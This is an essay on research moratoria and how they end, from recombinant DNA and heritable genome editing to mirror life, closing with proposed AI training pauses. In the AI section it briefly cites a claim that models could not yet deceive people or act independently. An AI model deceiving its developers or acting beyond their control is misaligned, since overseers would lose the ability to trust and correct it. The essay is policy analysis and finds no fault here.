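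The gene-editing summit's outcome was in structure a conditional moratorium that relied entirely on persuasion, although Xconomy's *Gene Edit Summit Leaders Stop Shy Of Call To Ban Germline Changes* described it as neither a ban nor a moratorium. The committee defined what should stop and what would have to change, but named no one to decide when society had agreed. It asked the academies to create a permanent international forum, which would only discuss and advise. It also said that each nation has authority over its own territory and that all nations share the human genome, so it is unclear whether agreement in one country would be enough. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Human gene editing is a social and political matter* noted that the organisers had not designed the summit to produce consensus even among its participants.

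*Human Genome Editing*, a February 2017 report by a committee of the US National Academies, concluded that regulators might permit clinical trials of heritable editing for serious diseases if the trials met a list of criteria. For instance, the parents would have no reasonable alternative, the gene would have a proven link to the disease, and doctors would plan to follow the children and later generations. The committee wanted the public to take part in reassessing the benefits and risks. Regulators would have to listen to public opinion, but they would no longer need consensus to go ahead.

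In November 2018, at the second summit in Hong Kong, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had already used CRISPR on twin girls, Lulu and Nana, to make them resistant to HIV (Foong 2025, *Call for a 10-Year Moratorium on Heritable Human Genome Editing*). He had met neither part of the 2015 test. The girls had no genetic disease to correct, and doctors already had safer ways to protect a child from a parent's HIV. A Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison.

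In their closing statement, the summit's organisers condemned the experiment and said it was time to work out a rigorous route towards clinical trials. This worried people who thought the public should first decide whether to go ahead at all.

### The 2019 proposal

Lander, Baylis and colleagues, in *Adopt a moratorium on heritable genome editing*, responded in March 2019 with a plan for a formal moratorium. Four of its eighteen signatories, including Berg, had been on the 2015 committee. They proposed the following steps:

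1. Each participating country would allow no clinical use of heritable editing for a fixed period, perhaps five years.
2. Meanwhile, countries would discuss the technical, medical and ethical questions and set up an international framework.
3. After that, a country that wanted to permit a particular use would give public notice and consult other countries for a further period, perhaps two years.
4. It would evaluate openly whether the use was justified.
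5. It would judge whether its own society broadly agreed that the use was appropriate.

The end of the fixed period would only open a procedure, and a country that took no further steps would keep its prohibition. This is a better use of a date than in Australia's five-year moratorium on animal cell therapies, where the date was the only condition.

Under the plan, countries would join voluntarily and keep the right to make their own decisions, according to the signatories' statement reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *Gene scientists call for moratorium on heritable genome editing* (2019). Other governments could object during the consultation but could not veto the outcome. Getz and Dellaire's *Moratorium on Human Genome Editing* (2019) explains that the moratorium covered only implanting edited embryos or creating children from edited sperm or eggs, and did not cover laboratory research.

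### A moratorium or a regulated pathway

The proposal divided the committee that had written the 2015 test. Jennifer Doudna, a CRISPR pioneer and committee member, did not sign it. Stem Cell Network NRW's *Call for Moratorium on Heritable Genome Editing Published* (2019) reports that she instead supported the science academies' plan to develop international standards. That January, two other committee members, George Daley and Robin Lovell-Badge, had argued for a responsible path to clinical use in *After the Storm*, an article written with Julie Steffann.

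A regulated pathway specifies what evidence scientists will need, whereas a moratorium may only require them to wait. Critics also doubted that a moratorium would stop the people it most needed to stop. BioNews' *Call for temporary ban on heritable genome editing in humans* quotes an objection that a moratorium would not have deterred He Jiankui, who had acted secretly and against a clear scientific consensus.

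That is probably true of He himself, but a pathway would not have deterred him either. Several foreign scientists knew about his plans and did not raise the alarm publicly, and a formal commitment by governments might have given them a clearer reason to. Supporters of the moratorium can also reply that technical standards assume people have already decided to proceed. Once a laboratory has met a published standard, it becomes awkward to refuse permission on the grounds that society hasn't made up its mind.

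The two sides were fairly close in practice, since neither wanted clinical use yet. Yeager's *Scientists Push for a Moratorium on Human Germline Editing* even lists the US academies and Britain's Royal Society, which sponsored the work on standards, among those who supported a prohibition until an international framework existed. In September 2020, their commission said that nobody should start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until researchers could reliably make precise changes without unwanted ones. It also asked each country to hold an extensive public dialogue before deciding. It is much easier for a government to prove that it has held a dialogue than to prove that a consensus exists, but it can hold the dialogue and then ignore what people said.

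### Back to a fixed term

At the third summit, in London in March 2023, the organisers called heritable editing unacceptable "at this time". They said the technique did not meet the necessary standards of safety and effectiveness, and that rules for using it responsibly were not in place. They wanted public discussion to continue, but their minimum conditions included legal approval, whereas the 2015 committee had asked for societal consensus.

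In May 2025 three cell and gene therapy organisations proposed a fixed period instead, calling for a ten-year worldwide moratorium on human germline genome editing (Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium*, 2025). The call followed a conference in Washington that March. The International Society for Cell and Gene Therapy (ISCT, 2025) gave three reasons: scientists lacked evidence of safety, few patients needed the technique while other therapies were advancing quickly, and there was no global ethical consensus. According to BioNews' *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the human germline*, the call has no legal force and is meant to guide national legislatures.

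Some of the signatories represent companies that make the other therapies, and a scandal over edited babies could hurt their business. They therefore have commercial as well as ethical reasons to want a halt, though their safety argument may still be right.

None of the three reasons explains why the halt should last ten years. In *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*, Smith and Hunt (2026) argue against any use "for at least the next 10 years" and also ask for a moratorium until robust ethical, legal and governance frameworks exist. These two conditions could be met at different times. The frameworks could be ready in 2031, before the ten-year minimum has passed, or still be missing in 2040, after it has.

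Companies have meanwhile begun early laboratory work. In November 2025, ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025) repeated the call in response to commercial efforts to "normalize" the technique. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) describes the New York laboratory of one such company, Origin Genomics. Its scientists extract stem cells from embryos donated by couples with serious inherited disorders in their families, and use the cells to test which gene editors might safely correct the mutations. NPR calls this work very early and says another American start-up, Preventive, is doing something similar.

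American law does not allow anyone to create a baby from an edited embryo. The main barrier is a clause that Congress has attached to annual spending laws since December 2015, which stops the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications for trials that would do this. A company with excellent evidence of safety would therefore have no American regulator able to judge that evidence. Research on IVF had much the same problem after the Ethics Advisory Board lapsed.

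### Who can tell that society agrees?

Gizmodo's *When will genetically modifying our children go mainstream* asked after the 2025 call how anyone would know that society was ready. An opinion poll is the obvious method, but its result depends on the question asked. In a survey of 20 places that the Pew Research Center published in December 2020, a median of 70% thought it appropriate to change a baby's genes to treat a serious disease that the baby would have at birth, and 14% thought so if the aim was to make the baby more intelligent. But 63% also called research on gene editing a misuse of technology. A government that wanted to allow gene editing to treat disease could cite this survey as evidence of public agreement, and so could opponents of the research.

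Britain has come closest to testing the alternatives, with mitochondrial donation, which replaces a small, separate part of the DNA in an egg or embryo with a donor's. Girls born this way can pass the change on. In 2012 the fertility regulator consulted the public through a representative survey, discussion workshops, open meetings and a questionnaire that anyone could answer. The survey and workshops found support, but more questionnaire respondents opposed the technique than supported it. The regulator told ministers that the public was broadly in favour, and in February 2015 the House of Commons approved the technique by 382 votes to 128.

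The regulator had good reason to trust the survey over the questionnaire, because people with strong objections are more likely to volunteer their views. Still, the result depended on which method it trusted, and it chose after seeing the answers. Parliament's three-to-one vote showed that the decision was legitimate, but not that society agreed, and many of those who lost continued to think the technique was wrong.

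Deciding which country's public must agree is just as difficult. About 70 countries forbid using genetically modified embryos to start a pregnancy, according to *Genetiškai redaguoti kūdikiai* on the Lithuanian news site diena.lt. If another country found strong public support and allowed it, the children could later move abroad and have children of their own. Requiring a worldwide consensus would respect other countries' interests, but it would let a few determined opponents block a treatment that most people in one country wanted. The 2019 proposal is a reasonable compromise because it gives foreigners a hearing and leaves the decision to national institutions. Its weakness is that the government proposing to permit the use would also judge whether its public agreed.

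Some scholars would rather begin with broader questions. In May 2025 the Global Observatory for Genome Editing, an international network, called for a charter on emerging technologies and human dignity, as Spiked Media's *Global Observatory for Genome Editing 2025* (2025) reports. A process like this might help people understand why they disagree, but it would not give regulators a rule for when to accept an application. Everyone is also less likely to agree on the answers as the questions become broader.

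### The warning about mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like left and right hands. Life almost always uses only one form of each, with "right-handed" building blocks for DNA and "left-handed" ones for proteins. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has made, would use the opposite forms throughout.

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that nobody should make mirror bacteria. Their paper, *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), starts from the fact that living things recognise one another's molecules largely by shape. Immune systems would probably struggle to detect mirror bacteria, and the viruses and many of the predators that normally kill bacteria might not be able to attack them. The bacteria could feed on simple nutrients that have no left- or right-handed form. In the worst case the group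 could not rule out, a mirror bacterium would spread through many ecosystems and kill a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. Most of the group had at first been sceptical of the risks, and some had hoped to make mirror bacteria themselves.

"Confronting risks of mirror life" argues that nobody should create mirror organisms "unless compelling evidence emerges that mirror life would not pose extraordinary dangers". It calls on funders and governments to rule out research aimed at creating them, and to prevent anyone from making a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins. It recommends no new restrictions on individual mirror molecules, which could be used in long-lasting drugs.

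In Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, the biochemist Andrew Ellington questioned both the size of the risk from mirror life and the need to raise it so early. According to kz24.news' *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, British government advisers thought that mirror molecules might also make it harder for a bacterium to infect ordinary cells.

The warning led to several meetings, including the *Paris Conference on Risks from Mirror Life* (2025) at the Institut Pasteur and one in Singapore in September 2026. In *Danger in the mirror*, Ireland (2026) reports that several American funders have refused to pay for attempts to create mirror life and that UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. But as of February 2026 no major scientific body had declared one, which disappointed Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert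 at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London. In March 2026 the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* called for clear "red lines" well before the technology becomes feasible.

The statements also set different standards. One of the entreaties from the 2025 Asilomar meeting is that nobody should create mirror life unless research "convincingly demonstrates that it would not pose severe risks". An organism about as dangerous as an ordinary serious pathogen might meet the *Science* condition, because its dangers would not be extraordinary, but fail this one. Neither text specifies who should judge the evidence.

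### Stopping before anyone can do it

The pauses of 1974 and 2012 interrupted research that scientists had already begun and wanted to resume. The scientists behind the mirror-life warning don't believe anyone is now trying to make mirror bacteria, and they think it will take at least ten years before anyone could. Stopping this early disrupts very little, because there are no staff to send home or half-finished experiments to abandon. It also means few people are pressing for a decision, so a vague condition can go unclarified for years.

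The timing matters because the first mirror bacterium could be very hard to control. In RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) argue that the knowledge of how to copy and modify it could spread quickly, so governments cannot wait and deal with the harms as they appear. They recommend that the United States promise never to develop mirror life, even if it suspects others of trying. They probably see little to gain from being second to make an organism that could also infect its makers.

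An early halt is harder to define, however. A pause on existing work can list current experiments, but a halt on a future capability has to identify the steps that lead to it, many of which have other uses. A mirror ribosome, which would assemble mirror proteins, could simplify drug manufacturing but would also bring a mirror cell much closer. Fady would prefer that nobody made one, but told Ireland he could accept it if nobody ever put it into a cell. *Building Decision Points Into Research's Slipperiest Slopes* (Evans, Callender and colleagues, 2025), two of whose authors had signed the *Science* warning, proposed points at which scientists and the public would decide whether the preliminary research should go further.

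Without such points, people can always say that it is too early to act. Sana Zakaria of RAND Europe said many of the people she consults think it is too early, and asked what signs would show that it no longer was and whose job it was to look for them. Noema's *The Doomsday Organism* cites a warning that ordinary, well-intentioned research would probably lead to mirror life eventually if nobody raised serious concerns.

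### Evidence that only the paused research could supply

Researchers could collect some evidence on the safety of genome editing because the 2015 committee stopped only clinical use. In 2020, two years after the birth of He's twins, a group led by Dieter Egli of Columbia University found that CRISPR could make embryos lose whole chromosomes. In June 2026 his group reported better results from base editing, which changes single letters of DNA without cutting both strands. *A New Gene Editing Technique May Reduce Some CRISPR Risks* (Hurt, 2026) reports that the researchers detected no chromosomal alterations but still called clinical use premature. Amander Clark of the University of California, Los Angeles, who was not involved, told reporters that six years earlier she had thought editing human embryos had no future, and that the new work had reopened the possibility.

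This evidence stops long before birth, because most countries that allow research on human embryos limit it to the first fourteen days. Doctors also can't fully check an embryo they intend to implant. Its cells may not all carry the same edits, and doctors can remove only a few without destroying it, so they may find no errors in the sample even though other cells contain them. Animal studies can reduce the uncertainty, but researchers could observe the long-term effects in humans only in children born from edited embryos and, eventually, in their descendants.

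If "resolved" in the 2015 test means certainty, the condition cannot be met. Regulators face similar uncertainty whenever a new drug moves from animals to its first patients, and they allow the trial if the earlier evidence is good enough and the patients accept the remaining risk. They could set a comparable standard for embryo editing, such as a maximum rate of unwanted changes in animal and embryo studies. The standard would have to be stricter than for a drug, because the child cannot consent and later generations could inherit any harm.

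Mirror life has no equivalent of a small first trial. Researchers can study its parts safely, and Fady's centre has listed experiments that would not bring anyone closer to making a mirror organism. The centre's simulations suggest that few existing antibiotics would work on mirror bacteria. The larger uncertainty is whether immune systems would recognise them. Fady thinks this would be fairly easy to test with a laboratory and some funding. If immune cells recognised mirror molecules well, much of the argument for the halt would weaken.

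But this would not show that a living mirror bacterium was harmless to crops, insects or soil. Somebody would have to make one to find out, and Adamala and colleagues oppose making even a weakened strain that could survive only in the laboratory. Asilomar's participants relied on such strains to restart their work in 1975. Once a mirror bacterium existed, however, somebody could remove its safeguards fairly easily, and a good result with a weakened strain would be little evidence that a stronger one was safe.

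The condition therefore comes close to what Horton, writing about solar geoengineering, calls a ban in practice. The signatories can defend this because they see little benefit in mirror bacteria. Chemists can already make useful mirror molecules without them, so the world would lose little if no one ever produced the evidence. This defence would not work for heritable editing in the rare cases where a couple has no other way to have a healthy child who is genetically theirs.

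## What makes a lifting condition work?

Pauses have tended to end soonest when somebody set a date for the next decision and gave the reviewers a question they could answer. The few restarts that lasted happened in stages, under a body that could keep changing the rules. But the sample is small, and each pattern has exceptions.

| Pause | Promised length | Actual length | Lifting condition | Adjudicator | Default | Coverage | What followed |
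|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | None, but a meeting due in early 1975 | 7 months | Hazards better evaluated, or adequate containment | None named; conference participants voted | Continues | No known violations | Federal rules in 1976, relaxed from 1978 |
| Fetal research (US), 1974 | 4 months from the commission's start | 10 months | A commission's recommendations | None needed | Continues | Research the health department ran or funded | Federal rules in 1975; a new moratorium in 1985 |
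| IVF (US), 1980 | None | 13 years | Review of each proposal by an ethics board | A board that no longer existed | Continues | Federal money only | A ban on funding embryo research in 1996 |
| Fetal tissue transplants (US), 1988 | "Temporary" | 4 years 10 months | A panel's advice at first, then nothing specific | The health department | Continues | Federal money only | A law protecting the research; new limits from 2019 to 2021 |
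| Pig organs (UK), 1997 | None | 2 months to appoint an authority; no trial approved by 2006 | An authority, and better evidence | Ministers, advised by the authority | Continues | Trials in Britain | Ordinary ethics committees took over |
| Pig tissue (US), 1997 | None | A few months for the first trial | Tests for a pig virus | The Food and Drug Administration | Continues | Trials in the US | Trials resumed one at a time |
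| Bird flu, 2012 | 60 days | 12 months | Time to explain the work and review policies | The researchers | Lapses, but they extended it | Researchers who joined | A US funding pause 21 months later |
| Enhanced viruses (US), 2014 | 9 months (an estimate) | 38 months | A new policy | The government | Continues | About 20 funded projects, nearly half later exempt | Another suspension in 2025 |
| Dangerous gain-of-function research (US), 2025 | 120 days to write a policy | 18 months by November 2026, and unfinished | A new policy in force | The government | Continues | Federal money; about 40 projects suspended | A funding ban on the most dangerous work |
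| Geoengineering, 2010 | None | 16 years so far | Adequate science, and perhaps regulation | None | Continues | Treaty members, by invitation | Reaffirmed in 2024 |
| Heritable genome editing, 2015 | None | Almost 11 years so far | Safety, regulation and "broad societal consensus" | None | Continues | Persuasion, plus national laws | A breach in 2018; a call for ten more years in 2025 |

### Setting a date

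Five of these pauses began with a date for a meeting, a report or a policy. Four of those five have ended, after between 7 and 38 months. Of the six that began without a date, only the American hold on pig tissue let research restart within a year. Two others lasted almost five years and thirteen years, Britain's xenotransplantation authority closed without approving a trial, and two halts continue with no foreseeable end.

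Most of the dates were missed. The Asilomar conference took place on time and the fetal research commission was only three weeks late, but the 2014 pause overran its estimate by 29 months. The commission only had to write recommendations, whereas the officials behind the 2014 pause had to agree on a policy and then abide by it. A deadline probably works better for a report than for an agreement.

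A pause with an end date may also have had an easier problem to begin with. When scientists proposed a five-year halt to heritable genome editing in 2019, Eric Lander told BioCentury that the term reflected how long they thought it would take to resolve the safety questions and establish governance. People who expect an answer soon are more likely to name a date. Dated pauses would then be shorter on average even if the dates had no effect.

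The body must also survive long enough to meet its deadline. In 1985 Congress imposed a moratorium on some fetal research and left the question to a new congressional ethics committee. According to Cook-Deegan, the committee operated for eight months and lost its funding in 1989 without issuing a report. The moratorium stayed in force until 1993.

### Someone who can answer the question

The two oldest halts that have not ended have no adjudicator, meaning nobody was named to decide whether the lifting condition has been met. This is the best evidence for naming one, but the 1974 pause on recombinant DNA also had none and ended in seven months. Most of the people at Asilomar wanted to get back to work, so they decided for themselves to end the pause. A named adjudicator can also refuse to lift a halt, as the American health department did for years after its own panel had approved fetal tissue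 transplants.

Whoever decides whether a condition has been met needs a question that evidence can settle. The Food and Drug Administration, for example, asked companies for a test that would detect one virus. In 2014 more than 200 scientists signed the Cambridge Working Group's declaration, which called for a halt to work on potential pandemic viruses until there had been a "quantitative, objective and credible assessment" of the risks and benefits. The 2014 pause might never have ended under that condition, because the government's assessment could not put a reliable figure on the risk. The pause's actual condition was a new policy, which officials could at least meet.

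Herzog and Parson sort moratoria by purpose. Some exist to assess and manage a risk, some are landmarks in a conflict of principle, and some are bargaining tools for reaching an agreement. A technical finding can end only the first kind. Cook-Deegan similarly contrasts recombinant DNA, where scientists could test the risks, with fetal research, where the two sides disagreed about abortion. A better adjudicator or a tighter deadline will do little to end a pause that is really about principle.

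The adjudicator also has to be able to keep working. The American board that reviewed IVF proposals disappeared partly because its budget went to a new commission that wrote reports on ethics. Otis Bowen, a later health secretary, intended to revive the board but left office just before he was to sign its charter. Cook-Deegan concludes that separate bodies should handle general deliberation and the review of individual projects.

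He offers gene therapy as a model. The recombinant DNA committee began reviewing gene therapy proposals in the 1980s and had considered 149 by December 1996. LeRoy Walters, who led its gene therapy group, told him that the committee's success may have depended on features such as open meetings, rotating members, and experts who knew the field but did not compete directly with the applicants. The committee's caseload is also evidence that a national review body can handle a busy field.

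### Stages and revisions

The two restarts that have held up best were gradual. Asilomar's participants sorted experiments by risk, and the Food and Drug Administration let pig-tissue trials resume one at a time. Reviewers could therefore approve some work without declaring the whole field safe, and learn from it before deciding on the rest. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) recommends a similar approach for biological research that uses AI, with review that matches the risk, starts before the research does, and continues throughout.

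However, the stages have to follow the risk, and those in the 2013 restart of bird flu research, which went country by country, did not. The two gradual restarts may also have lasted for another reason, which is that both dealt with hazards scientists could study. Nobody has tried a gradual restart in a dispute as bitter as the one over fetal tissue.

The evidence for a duty to revise is weaker, since NIH eventually relaxed its recombinant DNA guidelines without one. Better evidence comes from food law rather than a research moratorium. In 1958 Congress prohibited any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals. Scientists soon learned that about half of all chemicals might cause cancer in animals at very high doses, but the courts held that only Congress could change the rule, which it did in 1996.

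Fixed wording also causes trouble when legislators misunderstand the science. Bills against human cloning in at least 26 American states used at least 14 definitions, and some appeared to outlaw having identical twins. Kaan and colleagues worry that early laws on genome editing would freeze opinion while it was still developing. They prefer an "informed adaptive consensus", meaning professional norms that change with the science. Journals, funders and clinics would enforce the norms by refusing to deal with people who ignore them. Such norms would be much easier to revise than a statute, but they would leave most decisions to people inside the field, the arrangement that drew criticism after Asilomar and again in 2013.

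A duty to revise could combine some advantages of both. For instance, a law could require the review body to reconsider each risk class every year and publish its reasons for keeping or changing the rules.

### How much eleven cases can prove

Eleven cases are too few to separate the effects of all these features. Six of the eleven are American government decisions, and many people appear in more than one. Dated pauses also tended to concern narrower questions, so it is hard to tell whether the date or the question made the difference. In Stanford Law School's *On Asilomars*, the law professor Hank Greely writes that nobody can judge how effective the Asilomar process is with only a couple of examples.

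Even the dates are uncertain. Science News' *Research on Fetuses* (1975) reported on 3 May that the fetal research moratorium had ended, but it legally ended eighteen days later, when the commission submitted its recommendations. The table would also change if the 1974 pause on recombinant DNA ran until the federal guidelines appeared, which would make it 23 months long.

The cases are also famous ones, so they may not be representative. In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), Matthijs Maas argues that people underestimate how often societies hold back from a technology, because a weapon nobody built leaves little trace. He counts between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes that governments undertook or considered, most of which they abandoned. People also wrongly assume afterwards that a technology was abandoned because it could never have worked.

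But most of these cases had no lifting condition, so we can learn more from them about whether restraint is possible than about how to end it. The same is true of nuclear power. *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists it among the technologies that existing institutions have held back for a long time. Maas also warns against applying his examples too freely to AI. Restraint was easier when a technology had an uncertain payoff, no profitable uses during its development, or a single institution in charge, and he thinks these features are weaker or absent in AI.

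### How long an institution takes

A simple model shows how much the length of a moratorium depends on whether anyone is building the oversight body. Suppose the body has the same chance, r, of becoming ready each month. The average wait is then 1/r months. To see why, call the average wait M. One month always passes, and with probability 1 − r the body is still not ready and the wait starts again, so M = 1 + (1 − r)M, which gives M = 1/r.

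| Monthly chance (r) | Average wait | Better than even chance by | Chance it is still not ready after 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 months | Month 7 | 28% | 8% |
| 0.005 | 200 months | Month 139 | 94% | 89% |

A monthly chance of 0.1 might fit a body with a budget, staff and a chair who wants to finish, while 0.005 might fit one that many people support in principle but nobody has the job of creating. At 0.005, the wait averages almost seventeen years, though both pauses might look equally "temporary" when announced.

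A pause lasts longer when lifting it requires two things instead of one. If it requires both a rule and a review body, and each has a 0.1 chance of being finished in any given month, the average wait is 20 months when work on the second starts only after the first is finished. The average is just under 15 months if people work on both at once and the chances are independent.

The chance is unlikely to stay constant. It may rise as staff finish drafts and fall when an election or another crisis diverts attention. Nobody knows it in advance, so a long delay is evidence that it is low. Suppose that monthly chances of 0.1 and 0.005 seem equally likely at the start, which makes the expected wait 105 months. If the institution is still not ready after two years, the probability that the lower figure is correct has risen to about 92%, and the expected remaining wait is about 184 months. Officials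 who have missed one deadline should therefore explain what has changed before they ask people to trust another.

### Is one more month worth it?

Once a pause is under way, the practical question is whether to keep it for another month. A simple test is to continue if

(1 − q) × d × L > c

Here q is the share of the relevant work outside the pause, and d is how much another month of pausing would reduce the probability of serious harm if everyone took part. L is the loss if the harm happens, and c is the loss from pausing for a month. L and c must be in the same unit, such as money or years of healthy life.

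Suppose, with invented figures, that L = 1000, d = 0.005 and c = 3. If a fifth of the work is outside the pause (q = 0.2), another month is worth 0.8 × 0.005 × 1000 = 4. That is more than c, so the pause should continue. If half the work is outside (q = 0.5), another month is worth only 2.5 and the pause should end. With these figures, the answer changes when q reaches 0.4.

The value of d depends partly on how soon the institution is likely to open. Suppose that opening it would lower the probability of serious harm by 5 percentage points. If the chance that it opens this month is 0.1, then d is 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.005, as in the example. If the chance is 0.005, d falls to 0.00025. Even if only a fifth of the work falls outside the pause, the month's benefit is then 0.2, while its cost is still 3. On this reasoning, a pause is hard to justify if it waits for an institution that nobody is building.

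The halt itself may also add to d, because a virus that nobody makes this month cannot escape this month. But if researchers will make the same virus later with the same precautions, the halt only postpones most of the danger. And if the danger of the work alone outweighs the loss from halting it every month, whether or not an institution is coming, the argument supports a ban.

### What the test leaves out

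The test's biggest omission is the gain to those who do not pause. It counts their work as work that the pause fails to make safer, but they may also attract staff, win customers or take the lead. If, in the first example, these gains set back those pausing by 1.5 a month on the same scale, the month is worth 2.5 instead of 4, and the result changes from continuing the pause to lifting it.

This matters most when one participant stops alone. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models restraint in AI development, estimates that a leading developer could pause for about 12 months before a follower overtook it. Doubling the assumed period of rapid AI progress barely changes the estimate. But the model assumes that the follower starts six months behind, and a closer follower would presumably leave less time.

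But a pause may also slow outsiders, if they copy the people who pause. *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* points out that copying an existing technology is much easier than inventing it. *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour* answers the common claim that someone else will do the work anyway, and offers the 2012 bird flu pause as anecdotal evidence that a few scientists can sometimes affect the pace of a whole field.

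The test also treats every part of the work as equally dangerous, though the people who ignore a pause may be the most reckless. In 1980 the physician Martin Cline put recombinant DNA into two patients, in Israel and Italy, while his university's review board in Los Angeles was still considering his plan. The board rejected it the day after he finished. Cook-Deegan thinks research moratoria generally work well, but that isolated individuals may break them. Cline lost several grants and resigned as head of his department. That punishment could deter others who depended on a university and public money, but it would have mattered less to a privately funded group.

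A pause should get credit only for stopping work that would otherwise have happened. Medical Xpress (2019) reported this objection to the proposed moratorium on heritable genome editing. The NIH director could easily endorse the proposal because American law already barred his agency from funding clinical uses. In countries with such laws, another moratorium would add little to d, although it might still influence countries without them.

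The test also doesn't account for the possibility that a decision to resume may be hard to reverse. Herzog and Parson describe a worry that trials large enough to teach much about a new technology also create vested interests that resist control. If this is right, a month of extra caution is worth more than the formula implies. On the other hand, staff who leave during a long pause may not return, and some of the paused research might have helped prevent the harm people fear.

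For most real cases, nobody has reliable values for d or L, but the test still helps identify what people disagree about. Virologists and their critics mostly dispute how much danger a pause removes and what is lost by pausing. People who say that a rival country will carry on are arguing about q and the gain to outsiders, and better laboratory safety data would not resolve that disagreement.

### Should a pause lapse or continue?

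Ten of the eleven pauses continued by default, so there is little historical evidence about how pauses work when they end by default. The only one designed to lapse was the bird flu pause, and the researchers kept extending it.

Legislators have more experience with rules that lapse. Under a sunset clause, a law ends on a fixed date unless legislators renew it. The Westminster Foundation for Democracy (2022), which supports parliaments, says such clauses are especially common in controversial laws passed quickly during a crisis. The clauses make these laws easier to pass, since critics know they can reopen the argument later. They also force a review, though the foundation warns elsewhere that they are effective safeguards only if they are well drafted and the review is substantive.

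The same reassurance could help scientists accept a research pause. But if the pause lapses after a year and the oversight institution has a 10% chance of being completed each month, there is a 28% chance that the work will resume without oversight. If the monthly chance is 0.5%, that risk rises to 94%. If the pause instead continues until the institution exists, the work never resumes without oversight, but at the 0.5% rate researchers wait almost seventeen years on average. Lapse is therefore the better default when a mistake would be small and reversible, while continuation is better when one accident could spread beyond anybody's control.

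Whether a lifting condition works also depends on who has to build the institution. If they want the research to resume, a pause that lasts until the institution exists gives them a reason to finish it. NIH was in this position after 2014, though it still took more than three years. If they would be happy for the research never to resume, they can get that outcome by doing nothing, as several American health secretaries could with IVF. An election can replace officials who want the research with officials who don't, so whoever drafts the pause cannot rely on the current officials' motives.

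Kaan and colleagues say that moratoria usually either end after a specified event or run for a fixed term that can be extended by agreement. Their claim that an open-ended moratorium "cannot hold" is too strong as a prediction, since the halt on geoengineering has remained on paper for sixteen years, but it makes more sense as advice about drafting. An end date alone is not enough either. *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (2024) discusses the philosopher Thomas Metzinger's proposal to ban research that risks creating conscious AI until 2050, and notes that someone must still work out what would justify ending the ban early, extending it or changing its scope.

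A mixed default would avoid the worst results of both. On a fixed date, the lowest-risk work could resume under interim rules while the most dangerous work stayed on hold. A named official would have to renew the remaining halt every six months or so, publish the evidence for renewing it, and report progress on setting up the oversight institution. If the official missed a renewal deadline, the decision would pass to a substitute reviewer named in advance, a safeguard that the 1975 regulations on IVF lacked.

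## When would the proposed AI pauses end?

Most proposed AI pauses have no workable ending. Their supporters usually describe the work that should stop, then make restarting it depend on a date, a consensus or a safety standard that nobody has written yet. By November 2026, executives at OpenAI and Anthropic were proposing narrower limits that might be easier to lift, though they insisted they did not want development to stop.

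### Six months from March 2023

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that works on catastrophic risks, published the first prominent proposal for a pause on 22 March 2023. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer. If the companies did not agree quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

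During the six months, developers and independent experts would write shared safety protocols for outside experts to audit. The protocols were meant to ensure that any system following them was "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The signatories also wanted new AI regulators, tracking of large computing facilities and public money for safety research. But they made none of this a condition for resuming, so under a literal reading, a developer could have waited six months and started again with no protocols in place. The words "at least" allowed for a longer pause, but nobody was responsible for extending it.

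The signatories cited human cloning, heritable changes to human DNA, gain-of-function research and eugenics as precedents. These examples support their claim that societies can hold back from a technology, but they are poor models for a six-month pause. The American funding pause on gain-of-function research lasted 38 months, the halt on heritable editing has no foreseeable end, and most opponents of eugenics want it to end permanently.

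According to the business news site Inc. Russia, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, complained at the time that the letter missed most of the technical nuance about where a pause was needed. He had a point, since there was no agreed measure of how powerful GPT-4 was. OpenAI had contributed to this problem by not publishing the model's size or the computing power behind it.

No major developer announced a pause in response. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, launched his own AI company that July. In December Google announced a model that it said beat GPT-4 on most standard tests. Governments did not impose a moratorium either, although Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety in November.

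In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, gives a different reason for rejecting the 2023 proposal. He argues that developers would have had little use for the extra time. Models could not yet deceive people or act independently to any great extent, so studying their alignment (whether they pursue the goals their developers intend) was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn so much from today's models about what can go wrong that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This is a fair objection to pausing for laboratory research, but it is weaker against the signatories' other aim, because governments could have started hiring regulators without waiting for more capable models.

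### Until someone shows that it is safe

The Future of Life Institute's statement of October 2025 sets no end date for its proposed prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that would far outperform people at almost all mental tasks. The signatories want the prohibition to stay in force until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in".

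By default, the prohibition would continue. Nobody would have the job of deciding which scientists count, how many must agree, or how to measure public support. Researchers who disagree about whether current methods can produce superintelligence are unlikely to agree soon that somebody can build it safely.

The scope is also hard to apply because a developer would have to know before a training run whether it might produce superintelligence. But PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that developers often learn what a model can do only after building it.

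PauseAI (2024), a campaign group's proposal, uses a lower and more exact threshold. It would stop the training of general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, and a system would count if it met any of three tests:

- more than 10¹² parameters, the numerical settings that training adjusts;
- more than 10²⁵ calculations during training;
- capabilities that people expect to exceed GPT-4's.

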